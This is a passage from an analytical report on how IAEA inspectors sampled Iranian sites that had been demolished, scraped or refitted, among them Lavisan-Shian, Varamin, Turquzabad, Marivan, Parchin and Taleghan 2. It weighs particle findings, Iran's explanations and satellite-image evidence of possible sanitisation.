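Indoor sampling can fail too. The IAEA took samples in another country at a store where, according to Iran, a smuggling network had kept centrifuge parts in the mid-1990s. It found no nuclear material. In February 2006, the agency suggested that this could be because the premises had changed hands and been renovated, and because the parts had mostly stayed in their original packing (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006)).

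At Lavisan-Shian the buildings were gone, and inspectors could not tell from the site where a workshop had stood, where its ventilation had released air, or which door people had used to carry out waste. They had to sample soil, which would have received only the uranium that escaped from the buildings or spilled during the demolition.

Traces of the undeclared work at Lavisan-Shian would have been hard to find even in undisturbed soil. The IAEA later concluded that the work had involved drilling a disc of natural uranium metal into flakes, and these would not have changed the soil's isotope ratio.

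Suppose, for illustration, that one gram of natural uranium escaped and a bulldozer mixed it evenly through the top five centimetres of one hectare. At 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, that layer weighs 750 tonnes. If the soil naturally holds one microgram of uranium per gram, the layer already contains 750 grams. The escaped gram raises the concentration by about 0.13%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between patches of soil.

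The remaining option is to search for individual particles. If the gram of uranium consisted of metal grains a tenth of a millimetre across, there would be about 100,000 of them, or one in every 7.5 kilograms of soil, so a sample of a few hundred grams would probably contain none. If it had all become oxide particles one micrometre across, every gram of soil would hold more than 250 of them. In principle, an analyst could find one among the enormous number of mineral grains.

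Whether Iran took the topsoil away matters because removal takes most of the dust off the site, while mixing only dilutes it. If Iran also laid new soil, as Washington said, inspectors who sampled the surface would have collected earth that was not there when the centre was working. Vegetation samples may have had the same weakness, because any leaf that opened in the spring of 2004 had grown after the buildings came down.

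Uranium was still easy to find at Colonie after the clean-up, but that factory had released tonnes of it. A laboratory that drilled a single disc would have released far less. So the IAEA's warning about the soil would be reasonable whether Iran had removed the soil or only turned it over.

### Uranium on equipment the centre had bought

The agency then looked for equipment that had survived elsewhere. On 26 January 2006 it gave Iran a list of high-vacuum equipment that the Physics Research Centre had bought, and asked to see and sample the items where they were. The next day Iran showed inspectors some of these items at a technical university, and the inspectors took samples (IAEA's *Developments in the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2006)).

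A former head of the centre, who was also a professor at the university, met the agency a month later. He said he had used his position and connections at the centre to buy equipment for the university, and that as far as he knew, the vacuum equipment was for its physics department. Iran said the department had used it for vacuum coating and now used it for nanotechnology. Vacuum equipment has such uses, so the purchase alone could not show that anyone had worked with uranium.

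In June 2006, the IAEA reported that the samples contained a small number of particles of natural and highly enriched uranium, in another report in the same series, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006). Iran had replied in May that nobody had acquired the equipment for nuclear work or used it for that purpose, and that it was investigating how the particles had got there. The agency wrote that the finding made it more important to sample more of the centre's equipment and interview another of its former heads, but Iran had granted neither request.

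Press accounts attributed these particles to the wrong place. In May 2006, Dawn's *Traces of HEU found* quoted diplomats as saying that the swipes came from Lavisan-Shian. Lewis wrote that the equipment had been stored there. The IAEA's 2006 reports say only that the centre had bought the equipment and that Iran presented it at the university. They never place it at Lavisan-Shian, and the agency's samples from the site had contained no uranium that it could identify as nuclear material.

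The particles are also a poor match for the work the IAEA later described. According to Lewis, some were enriched to 36% and 54%, whereas the disc was natural uranium. The September 2004 report had already noted 36% particles in Iran, mainly at places that had held imported centrifuge parts. Lewis says Iran blamed the foreign supplier for contaminating the vacuum equipment, and the 36% particles fit an imported source reasonably well. The natural particles may have come from elsewhere, but the agency did not say in June 2006 whether their chemistry showed signs of processing.

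### The decision not to go back

The IAEA sampled the other three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 but not Lavisan-Shian, although one of the three, Varamin, had also lost most of its buildings. In 2021 it judged that visiting Lavisan-Shian after the levelling would have "no verification value". More soil samples would very probably have come back negative whether or not anyone had once worked with uranium there, so they could hardly have changed the agency's view.

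In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that further efforts to resolve the question were unlikely to be fruitful, citing the levelling of the site, the time that had passed and Iran's failure to provide information. It therefore stopped treating the matter as outstanding but, as Albright and colleagues point out, did not call it resolved. The agency did not withdraw its conclusion that Iran had used undeclared uranium at the site.

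Iran has denied this throughout, though its wording has changed. In August 2004 it told the agency that no nuclear material "declarable" under safeguards had been present, and that nobody had carried out fuel-cycle work at the site. In comments published by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran said there had been no nuclear material or activity there at all.

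## Uranium particles found at other sites that had been cleaned

Inspectors found no uranium at Lavisan-Shian, but they did find it at four other sites in Iran where someone had refitted rooms, demolished buildings or scraped the ground before sampling. The sites differ in the work done, the time that passed before sampling and the amount of uranium probably handled there, so they form a rough natural experiment on what cleaning removes. The comparison is imperfect because the uranium at some of these sites may not have come from the activity that the IAEA suspected.

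### Kalaye Electric, a refitted workshop

In February 2003, Iran told the IAEA that the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran had made parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. It said nobody had tested the machines with nuclear material, there or anywhere else in Iran. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, officials kept visiting inspectors out of one building in March, claiming it was used for storage and that no keys were available. In July, Iran refused to let the agency take environmental samples at the workshop.

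Inspectors finally took samples between 9 and 12 August. They saw "considerable modification" of the premises, which Iran attributed to turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes might affect the accuracy of the sampling.

Analysts nonetheless found particles of low-enriched uranium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) that did not match anything Iran had declared. The agency gave Iran the results on 16 September. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The tests, between 1999 and 2002, had used 1.9 kilograms of gas whose loss Iran had previously blamed on leaking valves.

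The particles alone may not explain this admission, because Iran was under other pressure too. On 12 September the IAEA's Board had told it to correct its failures by the end of October. The agency's centrifuge experts had also judged that Iran could not have developed its machines without testing them with the gas. By Iran's account, the tests could not have produced the highly enriched particles, because it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% with centrifuges. It attributed those particles to parts it had bought abroad, which it said were already contaminated.

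By June 2004 the IAEA doubted that the imported parts explained all the particles. Particles of uranium enriched to about 36% came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye and from a balancing machine that Iran had moved from Kalaye to another company, Farayand Technique. Both seemed to carry more than traces of this uranium, while the imported parts had hardly any. Even so, Iran's explanation was at least partly right. In 2022 the IAEA described some of the particles found in Iran in earlier years as "originating from imported centrifuge components".

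Particles can also seem to support a false story. Iran first claimed that the missing gas had leaked from the cylinders while they were in storage at Tehran's research reactor. The IAEA reported in February 2004 that samples from the storage area contained traces of uranium hexafluoride. The missing gas had actually gone into the centrifuges. Iran then attributed the traces to leaks from other bottles, an explanation the agency's experts also did not find credible.

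Kalaye supports Rauf's view that nuclear traces are hard to erase, at least in a building that is still standing. The work there mostly delayed the inspectors and hid the equipment from them. In early October 2003, Iran told the inspectors that it had scrapped all the centrifuges from the workshop. At the end of the month it showed them the machines, which it had been storing elsewhere in Tehran.

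### Varamin, a demolished pilot plant

The IAEA assesses that Varamin was a pilot plant that milled uranium ore and converted it into uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003. It also thinks the plant made uranium tetrafluoride and hexafluoride, the next two steps towards enrichment, on a laboratory scale. In May 2022 the agency said this laboratory work had "possibly" taken place, but it had dropped that qualifier by February 2025. The plant began in 1997 under the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian, according to Albright and colleagues' summary of the agency's May 2025 report.

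After work at Varamin ended, most of the buildings were demolished and containers were removed. The IAEA described scraping and landscaping at the site as "consistent with sanitisation". It did not ask Iran about Varamin until August 2019. Iran refused access in January 2020 but allowed it after the two sides reached an understanding that August. Inspectors took samples about 16 years after the demolition and still found uranium particles consistent with conversion work.

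Iran told the IAEA in 2022 that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The agency answered that neither its samples nor satellite images from 1999 to 2004 supported this. Iran objected, in a note in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that not finding sodium sulphate does not prove that none was made there. This is reasonable, especially since the salt dissolves easily in water and had 16 years to wash away. But it does not explain the uranium, since a site that produced salt could also have processed uranium.

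Iran and the IAEA also disagree about the demolition. Iran wrote in the same note that it had altered only one building at Varamin, to repurpose it. That is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's account, and clear satellite images from before and after 2004 should be able to settle the disagreement.

Varamin is the best evidence from Iran that uranium can remain at a site after demolition. Inspectors arrived there with photographs and a fairly detailed idea of what had happened, which the inspectors at Lavisan-Shian in 2004 did not have.

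### From Varamin to Turquzabad

Iran kept some of what it removed from Varamin. According to Albright and colleagues' account of the agency's findings, Iran characterised and sorted the equipment and material before shipping it in 13 containers, organised by how contaminated their contents were. Iran regarded five of the containers as "essential". The equipment included small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, which Iran International, a Persian-language news channel, described as heavily contaminated and possibly full.

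The sorting could have been a safety measure, since anyone closing a uranium plant would want to know which boxes were dangerous. Even so, it suggests that the people who packed the containers knew they were handling contaminated equipment. The label "essential" suggests that they meant to reuse some of it, which would have limited how much they could destroy.

The IAEA has indications, supported by its samples, that containers from Varamin eventually went to Turquzabad, an open-air store in Tehran. Iran complains that the agency bases this on a single poor-quality satellite image. The containers left Varamin around 2004, but the agency dates the storage at Turquzabad from 2009, so they presumably spent several years somewhere else.

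PBS's *Iran increases stock of near weapons grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says* reports that Turquzabad became publicly known in 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called it a secret nuclear warehouse in a speech at the United Nations. Satellite images showed items being removed before the speech, between mid-July and mid-August 2018, and the earthworks followed in November. The IAEA concluded that Iran had dismantled some containers on site and removed others intact, but Iran maintains that it dismantled them all. In August 2023, Iran promised to tell the agency where the pieces had gone, but it had not done so by February 2025.

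Inspectors took samples in February 2019, about three months after the earthworks began. Analysts first found particles of natural uranium whose composition suggested they came from a conversion plant. Further analysis of the same samples found low-enriched particles containing uranium-236, and others that were slightly depleted. The agency told Iran about these in September 2020. In its 2025 note, Iran also refers to uranium enriched up to 18% and says neither side can explain its origin.

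The natural particles fit the work that the IAEA describes at Varamin, but the enriched and depleted ones do not, because nobody is thought to have enriched uranium there. The agency concluded that they "must have come from another unknown location" and noted that they resembled particles that had come into Iran on imported centrifuge parts. The yard therefore held traces from at least two other places, although nobody is known to have processed uranium at the yard itself.

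The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the balancing machine was moved from Kalaye to Farayand. Moving contaminated equipment can give whoever is hiding it a second place to clean. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because inspectors cannot tell from particles in a storage site where the work was done.

Iran has offered several innocent explanations for the particles at Turquzabad. The Institute for Science and International Security (2019) reported that Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that "Particles can fly anywhere" and that a private company owned the warehouse. Fine uranium dust can travel a long way, as it did at Colonie. But wind would also have carried it to the neighbouring yards, and wind would not explain why the dust at a container store came from more than one source.

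Iran also gave the agency a technical explanation for the natural uranium particles. Inspectors checked it by taking samples at a uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas and at the conversion plant at Esfahan, and the agency then judged it "not technically credible". In its 2025 note, Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area with depots for goods such as detergents, textiles and tyres. It said that a tenant had made minor changes to the ground at the landlord's request before handing the property back, which could explain the scraping but not the uranium.

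### Marivan, and what "no longer outstanding" means

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, consists of an open-air test area with bunkers and a nearby group of support buildings. The IAEA assesses that Iran tested explosives there in 2003. Albright and colleagues report that four of the tests used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, in which explosives drive a shock wave inward to compress a core. The agency believes that Iran also planned a test with nuclear material and neutron detectors, but does not know whether that test took place. The weapons work at Marivan may therefore have left no uranium.

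Demolition of the support buildings began in July 2019. Albright and colleagues link it to an IAEA request to visit Marivan that year. But according to the IAEA's chronology, the agency first asked about Marivan in August 2019 and first requested access in January 2020. The demolition came immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. If Iran was trying to hide something, that news more likely prompted the demolition.

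Iran says it was not hiding anything. In 2022 it told the IAEA that a ministry had sold the support area to a private buyer, who knocked down the buildings to recover metal. In its 2025 note it attributed the demolition to scrap scavengers. It also said that all the debris was still there when inspectors came, and that the agency's deputy head for safeguards had agreed during the visit that this was not sanitization. If the debris was still there, the inspectors had more to sample than at Lavisan-Shian, where they could sample only soil and plants.

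Inspectors visited in 2020, about a year after the demolition began, and found particles of depleted uranium. According to Albright and colleagues, the inspectors could not get into the control bunker in the test area, and Iran later demolished it. Iran says the bunkers had sheltered bomb disposal crews and that it demolished them after unknown people had looted them. Whatever the reason for the demolition, inspectors lost the chance to sample an enclosed space at the centre of the suspected tests.

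Iran's explanations for the particles changed over time. In 2021 it said that the support area had served a mine that an organisation from another country managed until 1994, and had then stood empty. Satellite images contradicted the claim that it was empty, and the other country saw nothing in Iran's information to link the mining work to the particles. In 2022 Iran suggested sabotage. Between March and June 2023 it offered another "possible explanation", which the IAEA does not describe in its February 2025 report. On the basis of that explanation, the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding.

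The agency did not, however, accept Iran's account of the Marivan site. Iran's explanation addressed only where the depleted uranium particles came from, not what Iran did there. The agency bases its view of the tests on photographs and other information, and it still assesses that Iran planned to use nuclear material there in undeclared work. This is why it calls the matter "no longer outstanding" but not resolved.

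Lavisan-Shian has the same status, although the agency had no particles from that site to ask about. Iran treats both matters as closed, but in June 2026 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) still listed undeclared material and activities among the unresolved issues.

### Iran's case for sabotage

In talks with the IAEA in spring 2022, Iran suggested that a third party might have deliberately contaminated Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. The agency replied that Iran had provided no evidence. On 28 May 2025, Iran presented what it called "substantive traces of sabotage" at Turquzabad to the agency's deputy head for safeguards. In its note the following month, it offered further information about a "sabotage network". Iran said it had no recording of the incident because the cameras at Turquzabad were installed only after the media mentioned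 the site.

Someone could conceivably have planted the particles. Iran says the accusations rest on material from Israel, which it also accuses of sabotage and of assassinating its nuclear scientists. A government that wanted inspectors to find uranium at a particular spot might try to put some there, and a laboratory cannot tell from a particle who left it. Planted particles would be harder to pass off as genuine if they had to lie beneath ground that nobody had disturbed since 2004, but the agency's reports of May 2022 and February 2025 do not give the particles' locations within each site.

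Sabotage would have required someone to leave conversion particles at both Varamin and Turquzabad, and to add enriched and depleted particles at Turquzabad that resembled contamination already known from imported parts. A well-equipped intelligence service could perhaps have done this, but sabotage would not explain the movement of containers in 2018, for which Iran gives a separate explanation, or the satellite images that contradict what Iran has said about Varamin and Marivan.

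Iran's changing explanation for Marivan also weakens the argument. In 2022 it proposed sabotage at all three sites, but a year later it gave the agency a different explanation for Marivan. This suggests that the sabotage claim was at first a guess, not based on an investigation. The evidence Iran presented in 2025 may be better, but outsiders cannot judge it until Iran or the agency publishes the details.

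### The six sites compared

The table also includes Lavisan-Shian and Parchin, where Iranian staff took the samples. The intervals are the approximate times between the work on each site and the sampling.

| Site | Work done | Interval | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | Refitting of the workshop, between March and August 2003 | Up to 5 months | Environmental samples from the workshop, August 2003 | Low-enriched and highly enriched uranium |
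| Varamin | Demolition of most buildings, scraping, removal of containers, from late 2003 | 16 years | Environmental samples, 2020 | Processed uranium consistent with conversion |
| Turquzabad | Removal and dismantling of containers in 2018, scraping from November | 3 months | Environmental samples, February 2019 | Processed natural uranium, plus low-enriched and slightly depleted particles |
| Marivan | Demolition of support buildings from July 2019; demolition of bunkers after the visit | 1 year | Environmental samples, 2020 | Depleted uranium |
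| Lavisan-Shian | Razing of all buildings and levelling, winter of 2003–2004 | 3 to 7 months | Soil and vegetation, June 2004 | No nuclear material |
| Parchin | Building and earth works from 2012 | 3½ years | Samples that Iranian staff collected, September 2015 | Two particles of apparently processed natural uranium, too few for the IAEA to infer nuclear work |

Time seems to have mattered little. Inspectors found uranium at Varamin after 16 years but none at Lavisan-Shian after a few months. This fits the evidence from Colonie, where uranium oxide grains lasted for decades in soil and dust.

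The amount of uranium is a more likely explanation. The IAEA believes that Iran drilled at least one of ten metal discs at Lavisan-Shian. The discs weighed about 10 kilograms in total, so one would have weighed roughly a kilogram, and only a small part of that could have escaped as dust. A pilot plant working with ore would probably have handled much more. But by 2020 inspectors also knew more about what to look for, and their laboratories had probably improved since 2004. Six cases are too few to separate these influences.

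Of the four positive results, only the one from Varamin is a straightforward example of traces of secret work surviving a clean-up, and only if the IAEA is right about what happened there. At Kalaye, some of the uranium had probably arrived on imported parts. The particles at Turquzabad came from work done elsewhere, and those at Marivan may have been unrelated to the explosive tests.

### The sites that are missing

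The table cannot include a site that Iran cleaned so well that nobody ever suspected it. Suppose, for example, that a state has cleaned 20 sites and that half of them still hold detectable uranium. Suppose also that inspectors hear about eight of the ten sites with traces but only two of the ten without, because officials who clean carefully also keep secrets better. The inspectors find uranium at eight of the ten sites they sample. They might conclude that cleaning fails 80% of the time, when it fails 50% of the time.

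The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a thorough clean-up can attract attention. Lavisan-Shian came under scrutiny partly because satellite images showed bare earth where large buildings had stood. Yet Varamin lost most of its buildings at about the same time, and the agency did not ask about it for 15 years. An archive of documents that Israel seized from Iran helped identify some of these sites. Without it, more of them might be missing from the table.

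A site with negative samples counts as a successful clean-up only if other evidence shows that nuclear work took place there. In October 2003, for example, inspectors followed up public reports of enrichment at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran. The IAEA reported that they visited three locations and took samples but saw no work they could link to enrichment. The public reports may have been wrong, but a site that had once held a secret workshop would look the same to an inspector if its owners had removed every trace.

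Albright and colleagues count roughly 15 major Amad Plan sites besides the four that the IAEA investigated from 2019. The enriched particles at Turquzabad probably came from at least one more site, which the IAEA has not identified. The IAEA also does not know where the containers that left Turquzabad in 2018 are now.

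## Satellite images of the earthworks at Parchin and of later demolitions

The demolitions at Lavisan-Shian and Varamin were over before the IAEA asked about either site, so analysts had to reconstruct them from old satellite images. At Parchin they could follow the work as it happened, sometimes from images taken two weeks apart, but they still disagreed about whether Iran was removing evidence or renovating a building.

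### The alleged explosives chamber

In November 2011 the IAEA published information, much of it from member states, that Iran had built a chamber at Parchin for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. According to a later IAEA summary, Iran had made a large cylinder, installed it in 2000 and then built a building around it, which stayed in use until late 2003. The cylinder could supposedly contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosives, an amount suitable for hydrodynamic tests on mock-up bomb components.

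The cylinder matched a chamber described in publications by a foreign expert, whom the Institute for Science and International Security identified as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Iran confirmed that the expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001 but said he had worked on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when explosives compress carbon. Iran also told the IAEA that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

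Robert Kelley, a prominent sceptic, gave one of the more detailed public descriptions of the chamber in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, written in September 2015 when he was a fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He took its dimensions from anonymous intelligence sources. The steel cylinder was about 19 metres long and 4.6 metres across, and part of it was surrounded by a block of reinforced concrete 9 metres long and 7.6 metres wide and high. Kelley estimated that the steel weighed about 200 tonnes and the concrete about 700. His dimensions imply a similar weight for the steel and somewhat more for the concrete.

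Inspectors could have entered the building years before the dispute began. *Reviewing Parchin*, an August 2015 article by Butt, quotes Olli Heinonen, who headed IAEA safeguards when inspectors visited the complex twice in 2005. Iran had divided Parchin into four sectors and let the inspectors choose, on arrival, a sector and then any building inside it. On each visit they looked at more than five buildings, though not the one that later became important, took samples and found nothing suspicious.

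The 2005 visits therefore provide no direct evidence about that building. They count slightly in Iran's favour, because a government hiding an explosives chamber would have taken a risk by letting inspectors choose where to go. But Iran may have already removed the chamber, or judged that the inspectors did not know where to look.

### What the images showed from 2012 to 2015

According to the IAEA's 2015 assessment, commercial images taken after its request for access in February 2012 appeared to show that Iran had shrouded the building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid had run out of it. Iran had also demolished five other buildings or structures nearby and scraped and landscaped the ground over a large area.

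Albright and Avagyan published some of the images from the first few months and saw the first signs of a possible clean-up in one from 9 April 2012. On 7 June, water was flowing near the suspected chamber building, apparently from an object beside it. By 21 June the object stood next to another building to the south, where there were also traces of water, so they suggested that it was a water tank. In the same two weeks, Iran had carted away the debris of a demolished building and disturbed the ground around the northernmost building, which had previously looked unchanged. Iran had also dismantled the security perimeter, and the roads inside it were no longer visible.

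Pairs of images like these can date outdoor work to within a few weeks, but they are much less useful for work under a roof. Butt correctly argued that paving or bulldozing the ground outside a building could not clean its inside. He also argued that the public images did not show whether Iran had tried to clean the inside. The liquid and the replaced walls are better evidence of work on the building itself, but renovation can involve both.

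*Taleghan 2* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) puts the start of the clean-up in 2011, whereas Albright and Avagyan had found the first signs in April 2012. The IAEA published its suspicions about the chamber in November 2011 and requested access in February 2012. A clean-up that began in April 2012 looks like a reaction to the agency's interest, but a start early in 2011 would be harder to explain that way unless Iran already knew what the IAEA suspected.

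The argument resumed in the summer of 2015, while Iran and the IAEA were preparing for the visit that took place that September. Butt describes reports, apparently leaked by people in US intelligence, that Iran might be cleaning the site before the inspectors came. Much of the public discussion was about vehicles near the building, including supposed bulldozers. Iran said crews were repairing a road. Butt thought the position of parked vehicles revealed very little on its own, which is fair, since road repair and soil removal require much the same machines. But road repairs would not explain the earlier changes to the building's walls and roof.

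### Kelley's case that this was not sanitization

Albright and his colleagues at the Institute read the work as sanitization from the start. Frank Pabian, a satellite-imagery specialist who had retired from Los Alamos National Laboratory, was among those who later joined them. In *Revisiting Parchin*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2017) cited the "many suspicious site alterations" as part of the evidence that Iran had done secret weapons work there, but acknowledged that the IAEA had been unable to reach a definitive conclusion.

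In *Kelley on Parchin*, Kelley (2012) argued in June that the images had been misread and that nearly all the earth-moving was outside the site's fence. He thought workers to the south might be levelling a field for the foundation of a new structure. In the middle, trees that had stood for years were still there, so he doubted anyone had moved earth around them. The northern area was an old dump where trucks had been leaving soil since at least March 2000. The ground beside the test building, where he would have expected any contamination, looked untouched.

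Kelley's reading was reasonable given the images available when he wrote, apparently from May. But the image of 21 June showed extensive changes inside the perimeter, and the IAEA later reported scraping "at and around" the location. Iran rebuilt one of the demolished buildings, which fits Kelley's idea of ordinary construction, but it did not rebuild at least one other.

In 2015 Kelley added that Iran had not worked in a full circle around the building, so it was "clearly" not removing traces of nuclear material. That conclusion is too strong. The building was not surrounded by open ground, because one end stood against a concrete-faced bank and one side faced a hillside retaining wall. People clearing contaminated soil might also have dug only where they thought it was contaminated. Still, if Iran left bare soil beside the walls while scraping ground much further away, that would be an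 unlikely way to remove uranium dust.

#### Could the chamber have left unseen?

Kelley's most specific argument was that the chamber was so heavy that someone would probably have noticed its removal. Workers would first have had to break up a heavily reinforced concrete block, then cut thick steel into pieces and truck everything away. He accepted that this was possible, but wrote that the United States and other countries could watch the building several times a day and that no one had reported such an operation.

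Moving 900 tonnes would have been laborious, but it would have taken only 45 trips by trucks carrying 20 tonnes each, and those trips could have been spread over many months. Commercial satellites photograph a site only at separate moments, so the public images could easily have missed most of the trips. American reconnaissance satellites would have been more likely to capture them, but governments do not publish all their satellite images. The lack of a public report is therefore only modest evidence that no removal took place.

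Kelley also assumed that Iran would have removed the chamber while the site was under international scrutiny. By the IAEA's account, the building went out of use in late 2003, more than eight years before the agency asked to visit. Iran could have removed the chamber during that time and used the later works to clean or rebuild what was left. No published image shows the chamber being removed in either period.

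Kelley had expected such a massive concrete block to leave traces of a foundation, and pointed out that the IAEA's Director General had apparently seen none when he entered the building. In its report that December, more than two months after Kelley wrote, the IAEA described a floor with an "unusual cross-section" and a ventilation system that seemed incomplete. The block might once have stood there, but the agency did not explain what was unusual about the floor, so the description does not settle the question. The agency also did not give the size of the doors or say whether the building had a crane, both of which Kelley had said would be useful to know.

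#### Did the alleged tests need uranium?

The IAEA had linked the chamber to experiments with multipoint initiation, a way of setting off an explosive charge at many points at once. Kelley objected that these experiments use no uranium, so a chamber would have no uranium dust to contain. Even for tests that did use a little uranium, he considered a chamber expensive and unnecessary at a place like Parchin. He noted that the IAEA also accused Iran of doing such experiments at Marivan, without claiming that Iran had a chamber there.

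If Kelley was right about the experiments, the case that Iran scraped the soil to remove uranium is weaker. There could still have been a chamber, because Iran might have wanted one for other reasons, such as protecting its measuring equipment or keeping the tests quiet. A government might also want to remove incriminating equipment from a building that had never held any uranium.

An Iranian document that became public later suggests that at least one test used uranium. *New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety report on an experiment in the chamber in February 2003. The report records contamination from a "raw material" that its writer once calls "U". It comes from the archive that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018, so its value as evidence depends on whether that archive is authentic.

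Later findings weakened Kelley's comparison with Marivan. He placed the site near the Iraqi border and took the IAEA's refusal of Iranian offers to visit as a sign that it had little confidence in its own information. In December 2015 the agency corrected its earlier report, saying that the experiment had taken place at a location called Marivan, not in the region of that name. Inspectors visited that location in 2020 and found depleted uranium, though it may not have come from the explosives tests.

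#### Did Iran ever build it?

Kelley concluded that the chamber had never existed. Danilenko had said that he was designing such a chamber in 1999 and 2000, and Kelley did not believe that anyone could design, build and install one so quickly. He also doubted that Azarab, the Iranian factory in Arak named as the chamber's maker, could handle such heavy steelwork. He suspected that the intelligence came from a book about a future Russian project.

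Within weeks the IAEA had new evidence against this. At a meeting on 14 October 2015, Iran disputed the agency's satellite images and showed an aerial photograph of its own. The IAEA then obtained more images from several sources, one of them commercial. The agency wrote that these images supported earlier indications of "a large cylindrical object" at the location in the summer of 2000, the year Iran had allegedly installed the chamber there.

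These images make it much less likely that the whole story came from a book. But a large cylinder seen from above could also be a storage tank or a boiler. The IAEA did not publish the images with its report, so outsiders could not compare them with Iran's photograph.

In 2018, Israel released photographs from the archive, which gave Albright, Burkhard, Heinonen and Pabian more evidence. Some photographs showed the outside of the building, and others showed a large cylinder in a concrete block inside it. The four analysts compared them with satellite images and listed nine shared features, including two vent stacks, a row of windows, a manhole and the concrete-faced bank. The photographs show the chamber slightly east of the building's centreline, and a satellite image from 2000 shows the same offset at an early stage of construction.

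The exterior photograph shows a security fence that was visible from space between 2004 and 2011 but had gone by May 2012, so the picture must date from before the works had progressed far. Other photographs show workers making a large chamber in a factory whose interior resembles Azarab's in an online video.

Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran's denial of the chamber was false. If the photographs are genuine, that conclusion is hard to dispute. The matching features cannot prove the photographs are genuine, because a skilled forger could have worked from the same satellite images. But a forger would also have had to invent a consistent interior and a set of factory photographs. Together with the images from 2000, the photographs make it considerably more likely than not that Iran installed the chamber.

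In 2012 Kelley had proposed that Iran reworked the site for a new building, but in 2015 he suggested that it had done so to test the quality of the IAEA's intelligence. Such a bluff would explain the timing, but it would have been strange to keep up for more than three years, since it made Iran look guilty. Removing evidence is a simpler explanation, particularly if there had been a chamber. That judgement depends on the photographs and the timing, because images of the earthworks alone would look much the same in either case.

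### Mojdeh: clearing a bombed site

Israel bombed the Mojdeh site in Tehran twice in June 2025. The site once housed the headquarters of the organisation that succeeded the Amad Plan, and the IAEA had never been able to visit it. The Institute for Science and International Security compared images from the following weeks, which showed several buildings in ruins or badly damaged on 20 June. Clearing had begun by 3 July, but the remains of those buildings were still there.

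By 19 August, Iran had razed and cleared the Institute for Applied Physics, its workshop, and a building that analysts suspected of housing the Shahid Karimi Group, which the US Treasury has linked to missile and explosives projects. It had not yet started work on a damaged security building or a destroyed warehouse. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Iran was probably trying to remove evidence of weapons research before any inspection.

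The speed of the work is weak evidence for this. Bombed buildings are dangerous, and any city would want to clear ruins next to a university. Seven weeks is not remarkably fast for a few buildings. The order of the work is more suggestive, because the buildings most closely linked to weapons research were cleared first. But their owners may have had the most valuable equipment to salvage, or the most urgent need for new premises.

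Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso reported in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* in November 2025 that Iran had left most of the wreckage at its enrichment sites in place but had extensively cleared at least three bombed sites connected with weapons research. Debris still covered much of the Natanz complex and the centrifuge factory at Karaj. Inspectors already knew what the enrichment plants were for, so Iran had less to gain by hiding their remains.

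One would expect that pattern if Iran were concealing weapons work, but it has other possible explanations. Enrichment plants may contain toxic and radioactive material that makes clearing them slow, and Iran may have expected further attacks at those plants. Albright and colleagues wrote that the clearing at the weapons-related sites might be salvage and a prelude to rebuilding, or sanitization.

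Iran could have made an innocent explanation more credible by letting inspectors see the ruins or the rubble. But the IAEA had decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors, and on 2 July, the day before the first image that shows clearing, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Whatever Iran's motive, inspectors can no longer take swipe samples from the rooms in those buildings. Israel's bombs had destroyed many of the surfaces before Iranian crews began work.

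### Taleghan 2: covering a site while rebuilding it

The building in the Parchin chamber dispute appears in Iranian documents as Taleghan 1. Taleghan 2, a hall about 40 metres long, stood less than 200 metres away. According to the archive, it once held a smaller explosives chamber and an X-ray machine for photographing tests. Iran altered this building extensively after 2012 too, partly under a translucent pink cover, and the IAEA did not visit it in 2015. The Institute thinks the original equipment was probably gone after those works.

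Israel destroyed Taleghan 2 in an air strike on 25 October 2024. Iran has since cleared the ruins, built a new facility there, covered it in concrete and begun to repair it after another attack. The Institute followed the construction in several reports. *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High-Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) describes a large cylinder inside the new building, and *Imagery Update* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) describes the concrete. *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*, in The Times of Israel, covers the Institute's findings from September 2026.

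| Date of image | What was visible |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2024 | The building in ruins |
| 6 November 2024 | A makeshift structure over the ruins, and screens around the debris |
| 24 November 2024 | The screens gone, the structure still there |
| 24 August 2025 | A large black cover over the site |
| September – November 2025 | The cover gone; a metal cylinder about 36 metres long inside an unfinished building |
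| 25 December 2025 | Concrete going over the main building |
| 17 January 2026 | Concrete over nearly the whole facility, and piles of earth on the hill above |
| June 2026 | Concrete caps on holes left by Israeli bombs, after an attack in March |
| 13 September 2026 | A tarpaulin over the damaged facility, with cranes, dump trucks and concrete mixers at work |

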